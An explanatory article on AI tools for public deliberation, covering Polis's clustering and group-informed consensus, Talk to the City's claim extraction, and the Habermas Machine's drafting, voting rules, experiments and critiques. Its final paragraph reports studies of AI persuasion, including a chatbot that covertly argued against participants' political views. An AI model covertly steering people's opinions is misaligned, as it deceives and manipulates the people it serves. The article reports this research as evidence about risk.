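# AI-assisted public deliberation: the Habermas Machine, Polis and public input into AI

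## Deliberation, common ground and the problem of scale

AI-assisted public deliberation uses artificial intelligence to help people discuss a public question and find where they agree. The groups range from five people typing their views on the voting age to many thousands commenting on a government's plans. In some systems, a large language model (an AI system, trained on text, that can write, summarise and classify it) drafts a statement that everyone in a small group might endorse. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, presented in 2024, works this way. Other tools, such as Polis and Talk to the City, map the opinions of a large crowd and leave people to draw their own conclusions. Governments have used such tools when drafting rules, and AI companies have used them to ask the public how AI models should behave.

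These tools draw on deliberative democracy, a theory of what makes laws legitimate that is older than the technology. It holds that a law can command obedience only if it comes out of a public discussion, open to all on equal terms, in which people justified their positions to one another. Deliberation means discussion in which people give reasons, hear others' reasons and may change their minds before a decision.

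### What discussion adds to a vote or a poll

A vote counts people's preferences on the day, and a poll does much the same with a sample. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) lists weaknesses specific to polls: pollsters can ask only a few questions, the answers shift with the wording, and respondents never discuss a view that differs from theirs. Neither method shows whether people would keep their opinion after hearing the best case against it.

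Deliberation can change people's opinions substantially. In 2011 the Japanese government was considering replacing its pay-as-you-go pensions with individual private funds, and early polls put support close to 70%. Organisers then gave a random sample of citizens balanced briefing material and a long weekend of small-group discussion. Support fell from 69% before the discussion to 29% after it, once people realised that they would bear the investment risk themselves. This suggests that the initial support was more a reaction to a headline than a settled view. It doesn't prove that the later opinion was wiser, and whoever writes the briefing has some influence over the result.

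The Japanese event was a deliberative poll, a method that the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin invented. According to Democracy Journal's *Can We Deliberate Please*, organisers usually select around 500 people to represent the whole nation. A citizens' assembly is similar but often runs longer. Residents chosen by lot to mirror the population study a question and make recommendations. The 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate worked for nine months and produced 149 proposals.

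In *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?*, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore collects some evidence that such groups reach the same conclusions as the rest of the public would. Two thirds of Irish voters backed legalising abortion in the 2018 referendum, close to the share who had backed it in the Irish citizens' assembly. When French pollsters tested 14 of the climate convention's main proposals on the wider public, all but one won a majority, though by smaller margins than in the convention. The sociologist Dominique Schnapper argues, however, that the same people might reach a different result if someone else happened to speak first. Nobody has properly tested that, since organisers almost never run several identical assemblies side by side.

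The philosopher Cristina Lafont also raises an objection of principle. She asks why, even if the assembly reasons well, the millions who did not take part should defer to conclusions they don't share.

### Habermas on reasons and agreement

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave the theory much of its vocabulary, and one of the tools is named after him. He started from ordinary talk, in which anyone who asserts something implicitly guarantees that they could back it with good reasons, and the listener is free to answer yes or no. If the answer is no, the two can argue it out, or one of them can try to prevail by threats or manipulation. Habermas called action that aims at understanding "communicative" and action that aims at getting one's way with other people "strategic". Fuchs stresses in *Reason and Communication* that understanding in this sense need not end in agreement.

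Habermas used the word "discourse" for arguing under certain rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some of these rules: everyone able to speak and act may take part; everyone may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs; and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Where the rules hold, people are moved only by what Habermas called the "unforced force of the better argument". From this he concluded that a norm of action is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse.

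The word "could" matters because the test describes ideal conditions, which no actual meeting satisfies. Nor can anyone assemble all the people a norm affects, some of whom are not born yet, so the participants have to imagine the views of those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that with that much imagining, a real dialogue hardly differs from one conscientious person thinking alone. This objection is awkward for anyone who holds that people must actually talk, and it becomes a practical one when software can do some of the imagining.

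Habermas expected much less agreement from everyday politics. In *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation*, Habermas (2022) wrote that consensus in the public sphere is "in any case unattainable" and that "[t]o argue is to contradict." Citizens do have to share a commitment to the principles of their constitution. They disagree within those principles, and parliament settles each dispute by majority vote. The losing side can accept the result for the time being because the relevant proposals and objections were heard before the vote.

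DeepMind's researchers chose the name "Habermas Machine" with Habermas's ideal conditions in mind, under which, they say, agreement will emerge. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández rejects this reading of Habermas.

### Four things that pass for agreement

Suppose five people discuss whether to lower the voting age to 16. Three are for it and two against.

If they vote, 16 wins by three to two. That is a majority preference, and finding it takes no discussion. If they keep talking until one side persuades the other, they have a consensus, meaning that all, or nearly all, agree on the substance of the question.

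They might also settle on 17, or on 16 for local elections only, without anyone changing their mind. In *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, Zanetti (2011) defines compromise roughly as a case where the parties keep their own judgments but, because the decision cannot wait, all accept an option that doesn't fully convince them.

Or the five might sign a sentence such as "we agree that schools should teach voting, and disagree about the age". Common ground is whatever a group accepts as a shared basis for going on, and it may include a statement of where the group disagrees. The five would then have common ground without consensus, because they would be no closer to settling the question they came with.

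Common ground and consensus are easy to confuse because both can appear in the data as five approvals out of five. A perfect score for the sentence about schools doesn't show how the five would vote on the age. Vague statements can also get perfect scores. "Young people's views matter" would probably get one, but it wouldn't help anyone draft the law. A compromise on 17 might score badly with all five and still settle the matter.

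Which of these is more useful depends on what the group must do next. A parliament considering a bill needs a specific age, so the sentence about schools won't help it much. In a town where the two camps have stopped speaking, that sentence could be more useful than a narrow vote. Palomo Hernández observes that DeepMind's researchers moved from writing about "consensus" in 2022 to "common ground" by 2024.

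### Fishkin's trilemma

Five million people cannot all have a discussion with one another. Landemore puts the limit somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred participants. Above that, a smaller body has to deliberate on behalf of everyone else.

Fishkin describes the difficulty as a trilemma between political equality (every voice counts the same), mass participation and deliberation. Familiar institutions manage two of these and fail at the third:

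- **A national election** secures equality and mass participation. Deliberation suffers, because a citizen with one vote among millions has little reason to spend evenings studying pension finance.
- **An open online forum** allows discussion among as many people as care to join. Equality suffers, because those who join tend to have more time, better access or an organised interest behind them.
- **A deliberative poll** secures equality, since everyone has the same chance of selection, and it secures deliberation. Almost nobody gets to take part.

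The trilemma is a generalisation about existing institutions, not a proof that the three goals cannot all be met. Fishkin himself thinks there is a way to meet all three. In 2004 he and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a national holiday, Deliberation Day, on which the state would pay citizens to take part in local versions of a deliberative poll. The obvious obstacle is the cost, and Fishkin's group at Stanford has since worked on an automated moderator that could run very large numbers of small online discussions.

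France came closer than most countries to trying mass deliberation, and used very little technology. After the Yellow Vest protests, President Macron launched the Great National Debate, which ran for two months in 2019. Landemore reports about 10,000 local meetings with some 500,000 participants, 21 regional assemblies chosen by lot with a total of about 1,400 members, and 1.9 million contributions on a government website. She estimates that about 1.5% of the population took part directly.

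Even at that size, participation was unequal. Retired people, men and Macron's sympathisers were over-represented at the local meetings, while the working-class people from the urban fringe who had started the protests mostly stayed away. The website let people post but not reply to one another, so the largest part of the exercise was hardly deliberation. The organisers hired companies to analyse the millions of texts automatically, but nobody had a good method for combining the output of self-selected meetings, random assemblies and web posts into one result.

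### Landemore's proposal

Landemore's answer is to give up the ideal of "all minds engaged in one common deliberation" and settle for an approximation. She considers two.

The first is mass online deliberation, a design by the Russian engineer Cyril Velikanov. Thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands, enter a single virtual space, where algorithms cluster their proposals and send samples to randomly chosen participants to evaluate. Everyone can address the whole community and see an overview of its views without reading every proposal. Landemore has doubts about the design because participants select themselves and, in so large a crowd, most may just scroll.

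She prefers the second design, a large number of citizens' assemblies with rotating membership. As a thought experiment, she divides France's 67 million people into 670,000 assemblies of 100, then reshuffles them until everyone has talked to everyone else. That would take far too long, and most of the later conversations would repeat earlier ones. She therefore suggests that involving 10 to 15% of the population might be enough for legitimacy, provided that everyone is eligible to be drawn by lot. Even 10% would mean 6.7 million people, or 67,000 assemblies of 100, compared with the 21 that France held.

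AI is relevant because no state could staff that many assemblies. Software could facilitate discussions, translate, check facts and cluster arguments, which people now do at considerable expense. It could also do work that human staff could hardly do at this scale, such as tracking when conversations across thousands of groups have stopped producing new ideas, or passing promising ideas from one assembly to another. Landemore warns that a system that spreads whatever ideas become popular might spread hostility to a minority, and she suggests that an ethics committee oversee it.

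She rules out, as a substitute for deliberation, an AI system that takes in citizens' written opinions and works out a consensus from them. Such a system would give a far more detailed picture than a poll, but the citizens would not have exchanged reasons. She gives DeepMind's early research, which she knew of from a conversation in 2022, as an example.

In the 2024 version of *Can Artificial Intelligence Bring Deliberation to the Masses?*, Landemore answers the title question with "a qualified yes". *AI and Democratic Publics* contains the more sceptical view that deliberation among people chosen by lot is one part of a healthy democracy but a poor model of the whole, and that Macron's experiments are evidence of how it falls short in practice. Tessler and colleagues, who developed the Habermas Machine, think AI mediation could in principle extend to very large groups, but say that empirical,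 technical and theoretical work remains before it can do so.

### Who builds the tools

The most ambitious programme in this field is "plurality", which Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft, set out in a 2024 book of that title. They argue that technology should help people cooperate across their differences without erasing those differences, and they offer this as an alternative to both rule by experts with powerful AI and a libertarian internet in which everyone fends for themselves. Weyl also founded the Plurality Institute, which brings together researchers and practitioners who work on such technology.

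The tools come from a few groups with somewhat different motives. Colin Megill, Christopher Small and Michael Bjorkegren created Polis after the Occupy and Arab Spring protests to let large crowds work out what they think without a leader to speak for them. The non-profit Computational Democracy Project maintains it. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project to give the public more say over powerful new technologies. Its "alignment assemblies" gather public views on how AI should behave or be governed. The computer scientist Peter Eckersley, who died in 2022, founded the AI Objectives Institute, which wants AI and the institutions around it to serve human ends. The institute developed Talk to the City to summarise what large numbers of people say in their own words. The other two groups belong to Google. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded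 DeepMind as an AI research company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Jigsaw began in 2010 as Google Ideas, a think tank under Jared Cohen. It then built software against online threats such as censorship and harassment, and later began working on tools for summarising large public conversations.

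## How Polis, Talk to the City and the Habermas Machine find agreement

Polis uses people's votes to find where they agree, and Talk to the City uses what they write. The Habermas Machine writes a new statement and asks people whether they endorse it. The three tools could therefore find different agreements in the same group, and a minority can block a statement more easily under some of these methods than under others.

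### Polis: from votes to opinion groups

A Polis conversation begins with an open question, such as what should change in a town. Participants answer in short statements, ideally with one idea each, and vote agree, disagree or pass on other people's statements, which appear one at a time. They can respond to a statement only by voting on it or writing another. Organisers often add a few statements of their own so the first participants have something to vote on, and they can remove abusive or off-topic statements.

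Polis stores votes in a vote matrix, a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, in which agree is +1, disagree is −1 and pass is 0 (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). A big conversation can have thousands of statements, but most participants vote on fewer than 100, so more than 90% of the votes may be missing (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, 2023). Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement and drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements.

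Polis then maps the participants. With 500 statements, each person's votes form a list of 500 numbers, too many to plot directly. Polis uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the two combinations of statements on which participants differ most, and uses these as the map's axes. People who voted alike end up close together. Polis fills in missing votes with averages, which would bunch people who voted on only a few statements in the middle. To correct for this, it multiplies their distance from the centre by the square root of (all statements ÷ statements they voted on). Someone who voted on 25 statements out of 100 is moved twice as far from the centre.

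Polis then divides the people on the map into opinion groups using k-means, a clustering method that assigns each person to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best separated ones. To keep the number of groups from changing too often as votes arrive, Polis switches to a new number only after it has come out best four times in a row. There are always at least two groups, even if the participants hardly disagree, and never more than five, so a small minority with its own view on a single issue may well not get a group.

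The order in which people see statements is only partly random. A statement is more likely to appear if many people have agreed with it, if few have passed on it, or if votes on it help to place people on the map. New statements also get a large boost, which shrinks as votes come in. This uses people's time sensibly, but it means the missing votes aren't a random sample, so filling them in with averages is a fairly rough fix.

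### Group-informed consensus

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates for each group *g* and statement *c* how likely a member is to agree:

P(g, c) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted yet, and they soften the results when only a few people have. Passes count among "all votes", so a pass lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does. The score called group-informed consensus is the product of these estimates over all the groups:

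Group-informed consensus(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

Suppose that group A has 80 people and group B has 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in A (of 80) | Agree in B (of 20) | Total agreement | P for A | P for B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement X | 76 | 4 | 80% | 77/82 = 0.94 | 5/22 = 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Statement Y | 56 | 14 | 70% | 57/82 = 0.70 | 15/22 = 0.68 | 0.47 |

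X would win an ordinary vote count, but Y has more than twice its score because X has little support in group B. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the formula as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, since a small group that opposes a statement together can keep its score low even if everyone else is in favour. If all 20 members of B voted against a statement, its estimate for B would be 1/22, and its score could not rise above 0.05 even if everyone in A agreed with it.

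This gives people something close to a veto, but only if the clustering has put them in the same group. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary a lot with the choice of groups. Scores are also hard to compare across conversations, because a statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

### Other ways to score bridging

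Bridging means ranking statements by their support across opposed groups instead of by total support. One way is to score each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. Remesh, another platform where people write statements and respond to other people's, uses this score, usually with groups that the organisers have defined in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians.

The two formulas can rank statements differently. Suppose one statement has 90% approval in one group and 50% in the other, and a second has 60% in both. Ignoring the added 1 and 2, the product ranks the first higher (0.45 against 0.36), while the minimum ranks the second higher (0.6 against 0.5). Remesh's rule uses the minimum, so extra approval in the group that already likes a statement more doesn't raise its score.

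*The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, shows that multiplying the groups' approval rates, which is meant to find common ground, can favour a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support. Suppose there are groups of 70 and 30, and 60 people in total approve a statement. The product of the two approval rates is highest when 30 people in each group approve, which is everyone in the small group but only 43% of the large one. The lower of the two rates is highest when 60% of each group approves, which means 42 people and 18.

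Their main complaint, though, is that both platforms rely on a single division of the participants, even though people who agree about rents may disagree about policing. They propose using each of the other statements in turn to split the participants into those who approve it and those who don't, measuring how well the statement being scored does on both sides, and averaging the results. One version amounts to counting how often each pair of people who approve a statement disagree about everything else, and adding up the counts. A statement scores well if many people who otherwise vote differently approve it. On real voting data, these scores held up better than Polis's when votes were missing, which is a considerable advantage because most of the vote matrix is usually empty.

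### Talk to the City: from open text to claims

Polis takes no account of wording or reasons. Two people can agree with "the buses should change" because one wants more of them and the other wants fewer, and Polis will count two agreements. Talk to the City starts instead from longer answers, such as survey responses or interview transcripts. AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024) gives the example of a union that asks its members how to improve their working conditions. The organiser uploads the answers, and a language model (GPT-4 by default) does the rest:

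1. It extracts the separate opinions in each answer. In the *tttc-turbo documentation*, for one version of the tool, the developers call these atomic "claims".
2. It sorts the claims into topics and subtopics and merges those that repeat one another.
3. It links each claim to the quotations that support it.
4. It compares groups of respondents, and suggests what their disagreements turn on.

If a union member writes that the night shift is short of staff and the heating has been off since November, the model should produce one claim about staffing and another about heating, each linked to the original sentence. Readers of the report can start from the topics and click through to what people wrote.

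Agreement here mostly means that several people brought up the same thing, which is weaker evidence than a vote. If 30 of 100 members mention the heating, the other 70 may agree, disagree or never have thought about it. Participants also don't exchange views with each other, which the AI Objectives Institute lists as a deliberate limitation.

Talk to the City usually costs less than $10 for about 100 paragraph-long answers, and it is reasonably accurate. In a case study of interviews with formerly incarcerated people in Michigan, the model extracted 529 claims. Reviewers found fault with about 5% of them and removed just under 3%. They also objected to some of the language, such as the word "convict", which went against the community's norms. In other reports, up to 10% of the claims were redundant or under the wrong topic. These error rates don't measure how much the model missed.

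### What a summary leaves out

Beth Simone Noveck raises a more general objection about that gap in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). She argues that automatic summaries are not neutral, because choosing what to keep also determines which views an institution will never hear about. A human summariser has the same power, but governments turn to automatic summaries when there is too much for their staff to read, so an omission is more likely to go unnoticed. The organiser has some of this power too. In Talk to the City, whoever creates the report can edit the model's instructions, suggest the main themes and decide how aggressively to merge similar claims.

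Noveck's remedies include traceability, which lets readers follow each finding back to the evidence, and contestability, which lets the people summarised challenge it. Talk to the City's quotations are a form of traceability. Talk to the City Turbo also has a button for reporting that a claim is inaccurate, in the wrong category or not part of the data. Only the last option worked when the developers wrote the documentation.

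Links to quotations help readers check the claims in a report, but they don't help much in finding what the report left out. To find omissions, Small and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a language model score how well a summary represents each comment, so that a human editor can look at the comments with the lowest scores. They also wanted to show the summaries to participants. Their tests suggest that participants could quickly correct unclear summaries. For example, when Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarised one Polis conversation, it wrote that a group "mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis", which leaves it unclear what the group thought about the crisis.

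### The Habermas Machine: drafting by simulated election

Habermas Machine participants end up endorsing a text that none of them wrote. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues modelled the process on caucus mediation, in which a mediator hears each person privately and the participants do not speak to one another (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

A group usually has five members, who each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Two language models then produce a draft. The researchers made both by further training Chinchilla, an older DeepMind model. The larger one, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), uses the question and the opinions to write 16 candidate group statements. Its further training used statements that earlier participants had rated highly.

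The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the personalised reward model. It takes one person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates. It learned from earlier participants' rankings through the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each statement a score and assumes that a person is more likely to prefer the higher-scoring of two statements when the gap between their scores is larger. In the usual form, equal scores mean a 50% chance of preferring either statement, and a gap of one point means about a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one.

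The system then runs a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as ballots. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), only the winner from each group of 16 candidates advances, and participants receive four such winners. The system therefore eliminates 60 of the 64 candidates before any human votes.

The participants then rank the four statements themselves, and an election based on their rankings picks the winner. Each person writes a private critique of the winning statement. The larger model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write revised versions, which go through the same selection. Finally, the participants choose between the original winner and the revised one. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

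Small and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model could predict votes in Polis quite reliably, and warned that replacing groups of people with simulations would be catastrophic for deliberation. The Habermas Machine uses its predictions only to make a shortlist of statements, but people can't vote for a statement that was left off it. Tessler and colleagues noted in 2026 that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and that the 2024 system did nothing to make the candidate statements diverse except prevent exact duplicates.

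### A five-person election

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs. An option that beats each of the others head to head wins. If no option does this, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares the strength of these chains of victories. DeepMind's researchers were drawn to it partly because identical or nearly identical statements should not split the vote, which is useful when a single model writes all the candidate statements.

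Suppose five people choose between a text that suits the majority, a text that suits the minority and a compromise. Three people rank the majority's text first, the compromise second and the minority's text last. The other two rank them in the reverse order. The majority's text beats each of the others by three to two, so it wins, although two of the five people like it least.

If one of the three majority members instead ranks the compromise first and the majority's text second, the compromise beats the majority's text by three to two, because the two minority members also prefer it. It still beats the minority's text by three to two. The compromise therefore wins even though only one person ranked it first, and it would have come last in an election that counted only first choices. The Schulze method is good at finding such compromises, but only if someone in the majority is willing to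 rank the compromise above the majority's text, so the method alone does not protect the minority.

Polis's formula would have given the compromise the highest score in both cases, if the three and the two counted as opinion groups and everyone agreed with their first and second choices. The majority's text would score 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.2, and the compromise 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.6.

For this reason, Chooi and colleagues think the Schulze method is the wrong rule for finding common ground. They recommend the proportional veto core instead, an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin. A coalition can block a statement if the share of the alternatives that its members all prefer to that statement is larger than the share of people outside the coalition. In the first election, the two minority members are 40% of the group, so 60% are outside their coalition. Both prefer two of the three texts (67%) to the majority's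 text, so they can block it. The three majority members can block the minority's text in the same way, but no coalition can block the compromise.

To see how much this matters in practice, they simulated voters with a language model and measured roughly what share of them would have to be ignored before no coalition could block the winner. On abortion, the average was about 1% for the Schulze method, 0.1% for a rule based on vetoes and 9% for counting only first choices. The Schulze method therefore did worse than the veto rule but still fairly well, at least with simulated voters. A veto rule also depends on which statements are in the pool. If the model mostly writes statements that one side likes, that side can block the rest more easily.

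Tessler and colleagues accept that the voting rule is a choice and that a different one could amplify minority voices. A 2022 predecessor of the Habermas Machine tried rules based on how strongly people were predicted to approve, including one that considered only the most dissenting participant, but such rules reward people for exaggerating. A minority can also have influence through the critiques, which can change the text itself, though the experiments have to show whether they do.

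### Several statements instead of one

In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish and colleagues look for a slate, a short list of statements that represents people in proportion to their numbers, rather than assuming that the group needs a single text. One standard they draw on, justified representation, prevents a large enough group of like-minded participants from being left out entirely. If five statements are to represent 100 people, then whenever 20 of them could all agree on some statement, at least one of those 20 must approve of something on the slate.

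Much as in the Habermas Machine, the language model predicts how much each participant would agree with any new statement, and it writes statements that a particular subset of the participants would support. In a pilot, the researchers reduced the free-text opinions of 100 US residents on abortion policy to a slate of five statements. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), presents a more practical version and reports that GPT-4o was poor at identifying which participants belonged together. This version therefore identifies a like-minded group first and uses the model only to write the group's statement.

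A slate can include a minority's view in full, without weakening it to win the majority's agreement. As a result, the statements may contradict one another. Five statements on abortion could give a legislator a fair picture of how opinion divides, but they would not settle what the law should be.

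## What the Habermas Machine experiments show, and whether it is deliberation

Google DeepMind trained and tested the Habermas Machine in 2023 with 5,734 adults in the UK. Most came from an online platform that pays people to take part in research, so they were a convenience sample. Only one group, the 200 members of a separate virtual citizens' assembly, mirrored the population in age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. No public decision depended on what the participants wrote.

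### Against human mediators

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each as mediator. The mediators received training in writing group statements and earned a bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. For each question, the other members read one statement from the machine and one from the mediator. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time.

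That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it applies only to first drafts, because this experiment had no critique round. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average, against 105), and people tended to rate longer statements higher. But participants still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements when the researchers controlled for length.

Then 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative, better at conveying the majority's view and less influenced by the writer's opinion. Their ratings of the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The summary printed with the paper nonetheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages, presumably because the raters saw less of the writer's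 opinion in its statements.

Tessler and colleagues consider the machine's speed more important than its winning margin. It took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. The researchers also tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election contributed most to people's approval. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model, did worse when they simply instructed it to do the same job.

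The critique round helped too. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 people in 349 groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. Because they might just have liked the version they had worked on, the researchers had another 50 groups write critiques and then judge new statements, some generated using the critiques and some without them. People ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, which is good evidence that the critiques improved the text.

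### What happened to people's views

Before and after the discussions, participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "taxes are too high". The researchers defined group agreement as the gap between the percentages of the group on each side. If four of five people agree and one disagrees, the gap is 60 percentage points.

The gap between the percentages of group members on the larger and smaller sides rose by about 8 points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the smaller side to the larger adds 40 points, so the average gain equals roughly one net switch in every five discussions. In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Members of a unanimous group were all on the same side of the question, but they could still want quite different policies.

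Participants reported no change of view in 60% of the discussions and a move towards the group in 30%. But in two thirds of the discussions, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. Both results can be true if the machine sometimes expressed people's existing views better than they had.

To test whether learning what others thought was enough to bring people closer together, the researchers had 75 more groups read and rate one another's opinions without any group statement. Agreement did not rise. The paper's summary describes these participants as having "directly exchanged views", which overstates what they did, since they could not reply to one another. The experiment shows that mediation increases agreement more than reading others' opinions does, but it doesn't show how the machine compares with an ordinary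 conversation.

It is also unclear whether the AI caused views to converge. In an exploratory analysis, they converged even in rounds where the group had preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's. The researchers suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause, whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

### Majorities and minorities

To estimate how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statements, the researchers used a language model that turns text into a list of numbers. They drew a line between a text stating clear agreement with a position and one stating clear disagreement, then placed every opinion and group statement along it.

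People in the minority made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. It seems that the first statements leaned towards the majority and the machine revised them after the minority objected. The measure is fairly rough, because an opinion's place on the line explains only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed with the position.

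Although the minority gained space in the text, people's views more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of the discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. Exposure to majority-leaning statements doesn't seem to explain this, since groups that saw more of them did not shift further towards the majority. A good score for representing minorities in the text therefore doesn't guarantee that they keep their supporters.

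### The virtual citizens' assembly

The 200 representative participants met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement within the groups rose much as before. Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also check whether opinion across the whole assembly moved in one direction. They found some evidence that it did on five of the nine questions.

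| Position | Support before | Support after | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit did not change. Because the analysis was exploratory and covered nine questions, one or two of the marginal shifts could be due to chance, but the results on prisons and asylum are harder to explain that way.

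The assembly heard no experts and had no fact-finding phase, unlike the Japanese pension poll, where briefing material was central. The machine doesn't check facts either, so if participants are misinformed, its statement may contain their errors. Participants changed their views in response to one another's opinions, as combined by the machine, so the shifts don't show what they would think after studying the subject.

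### Whether it is deliberation

Several critics argue that the participants did not deliberate, however much they liked the result, because deliberation requires people to answer one another's reasons and users of the Habermas Machine never meet. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, a researcher in the ethics of technology, asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. According to Palomo Hernández, participants only write twice and evaluate twice, always alone.

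Everyone agrees that the participants never meet, so the disagreement is about what deliberation requires. If it only requires that people give reasons, hear other people's reasons and be able to change their minds, the Habermas Machine does reasonably well. Participants usually justified their opinions, the group statement included some of that reasoning, and some people changed their views.

The Habermas Machine process lacks an obligation to reply. In Habermas's account, someone who rejects a claim can ask for the reasons behind it. A participant who rejects a group statement gets another draft, which may or may not reflect the objection, and nobody explains why. On the stricter definition, then, the critics are right that this is not deliberation.

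Palomo Hernández adds that the machine takes people's preferences as given and searches for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should help people work out what to prefer. The changes in participants' views weaken this objection somewhat, but the experiments don't show whether an argument persuaded people or they went along with the group. Simple conformity is unlikely, because the people who only read one another's opinions could also see which way the others leaned, and their views did not shift. Still, a text presented as the group's own view may put more pressure on people than four separate opinions.

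Sætra also points out that the researchers never measured whether participants came to respect or trust one another. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that trust and empathy may suffer when people don't meet, and say it is an open question whether a good proposal needs them. They see privacy as an advantage because people can express unpopular views without facing the others. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a viewpoint, and they often said they had learned about other people's views. Privacy is useful in a group that one or two people would otherwise dominate, but it doesn't help two opposing camps in a town start speaking again.

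Another criticism is that the machine makes agreement the goal, which Habermas did not. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce. According to Zaghouani's summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition of discourse, not its purpose. Palomo Hernández writes that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing but may not reach agreement, while the machine has failed unless it produces a statement they accept.

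Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include disagreement, and nothing in the design rules out a statement that records disagreement. But the experiments' approval scores don't distinguish such statements from ones that settle the question. The machine also always returns a text, so a group can conclude that it has nothing useful in common only if a draft with that conclusion wins.

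Their most persuasive reply is that the tool belongs inside a larger process, with carefully selected participants and expert evidence. If people argue face to face and use the machine only to draft the text they will vote on, most of the objection no longer applies. AI can also help with the conversation itself. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. But this reply means that the deliberation happens mostly outside the machine.

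### Who chose the questions

Palomo Hernández also objects that AI set the agenda. The researchers wrote 175 sample questions, had a language model generate 10,000 more in the same style, and then removed any that seemed unclear, unsafe or likely to provoke offensive comments, which left about 5,500. The samples included one about horoscopes but, Palomo Hernández notes, none about regulating big technology companies. A model that imitates past controversies is also unlikely to raise a new one.

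This is a fair description of the experiment, but people wrote the sample questions and vetted the generated ones, and the tool works just as well with questions that a parliament or the participants choose. Palomo Hernández concedes that generating the questions is not exactly part of the machine. The vetting matters more for what the results prove, because the researchers removed the questions most likely to make people abusive and so can't say how the machine would handle them.

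### A mediator with a slant

A biased mediator could lead a whole assembly to the same conclusion, which would look much like the assembly's shifts on prisons and asylum. The researchers therefore checked whether groups moved further towards a position when more of their statements leaned towards it relative to the group's middle opinion. They found no significant link. This is some reassurance about accidental bias, but the check covered only which side a statement favoured, so it could miss a statement that took a balanced position but left out one side's best argument.

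Deliberate bias is a different risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more persuasive than debate champions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment with 3,160 participants, seems more reassuring. Some participants used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

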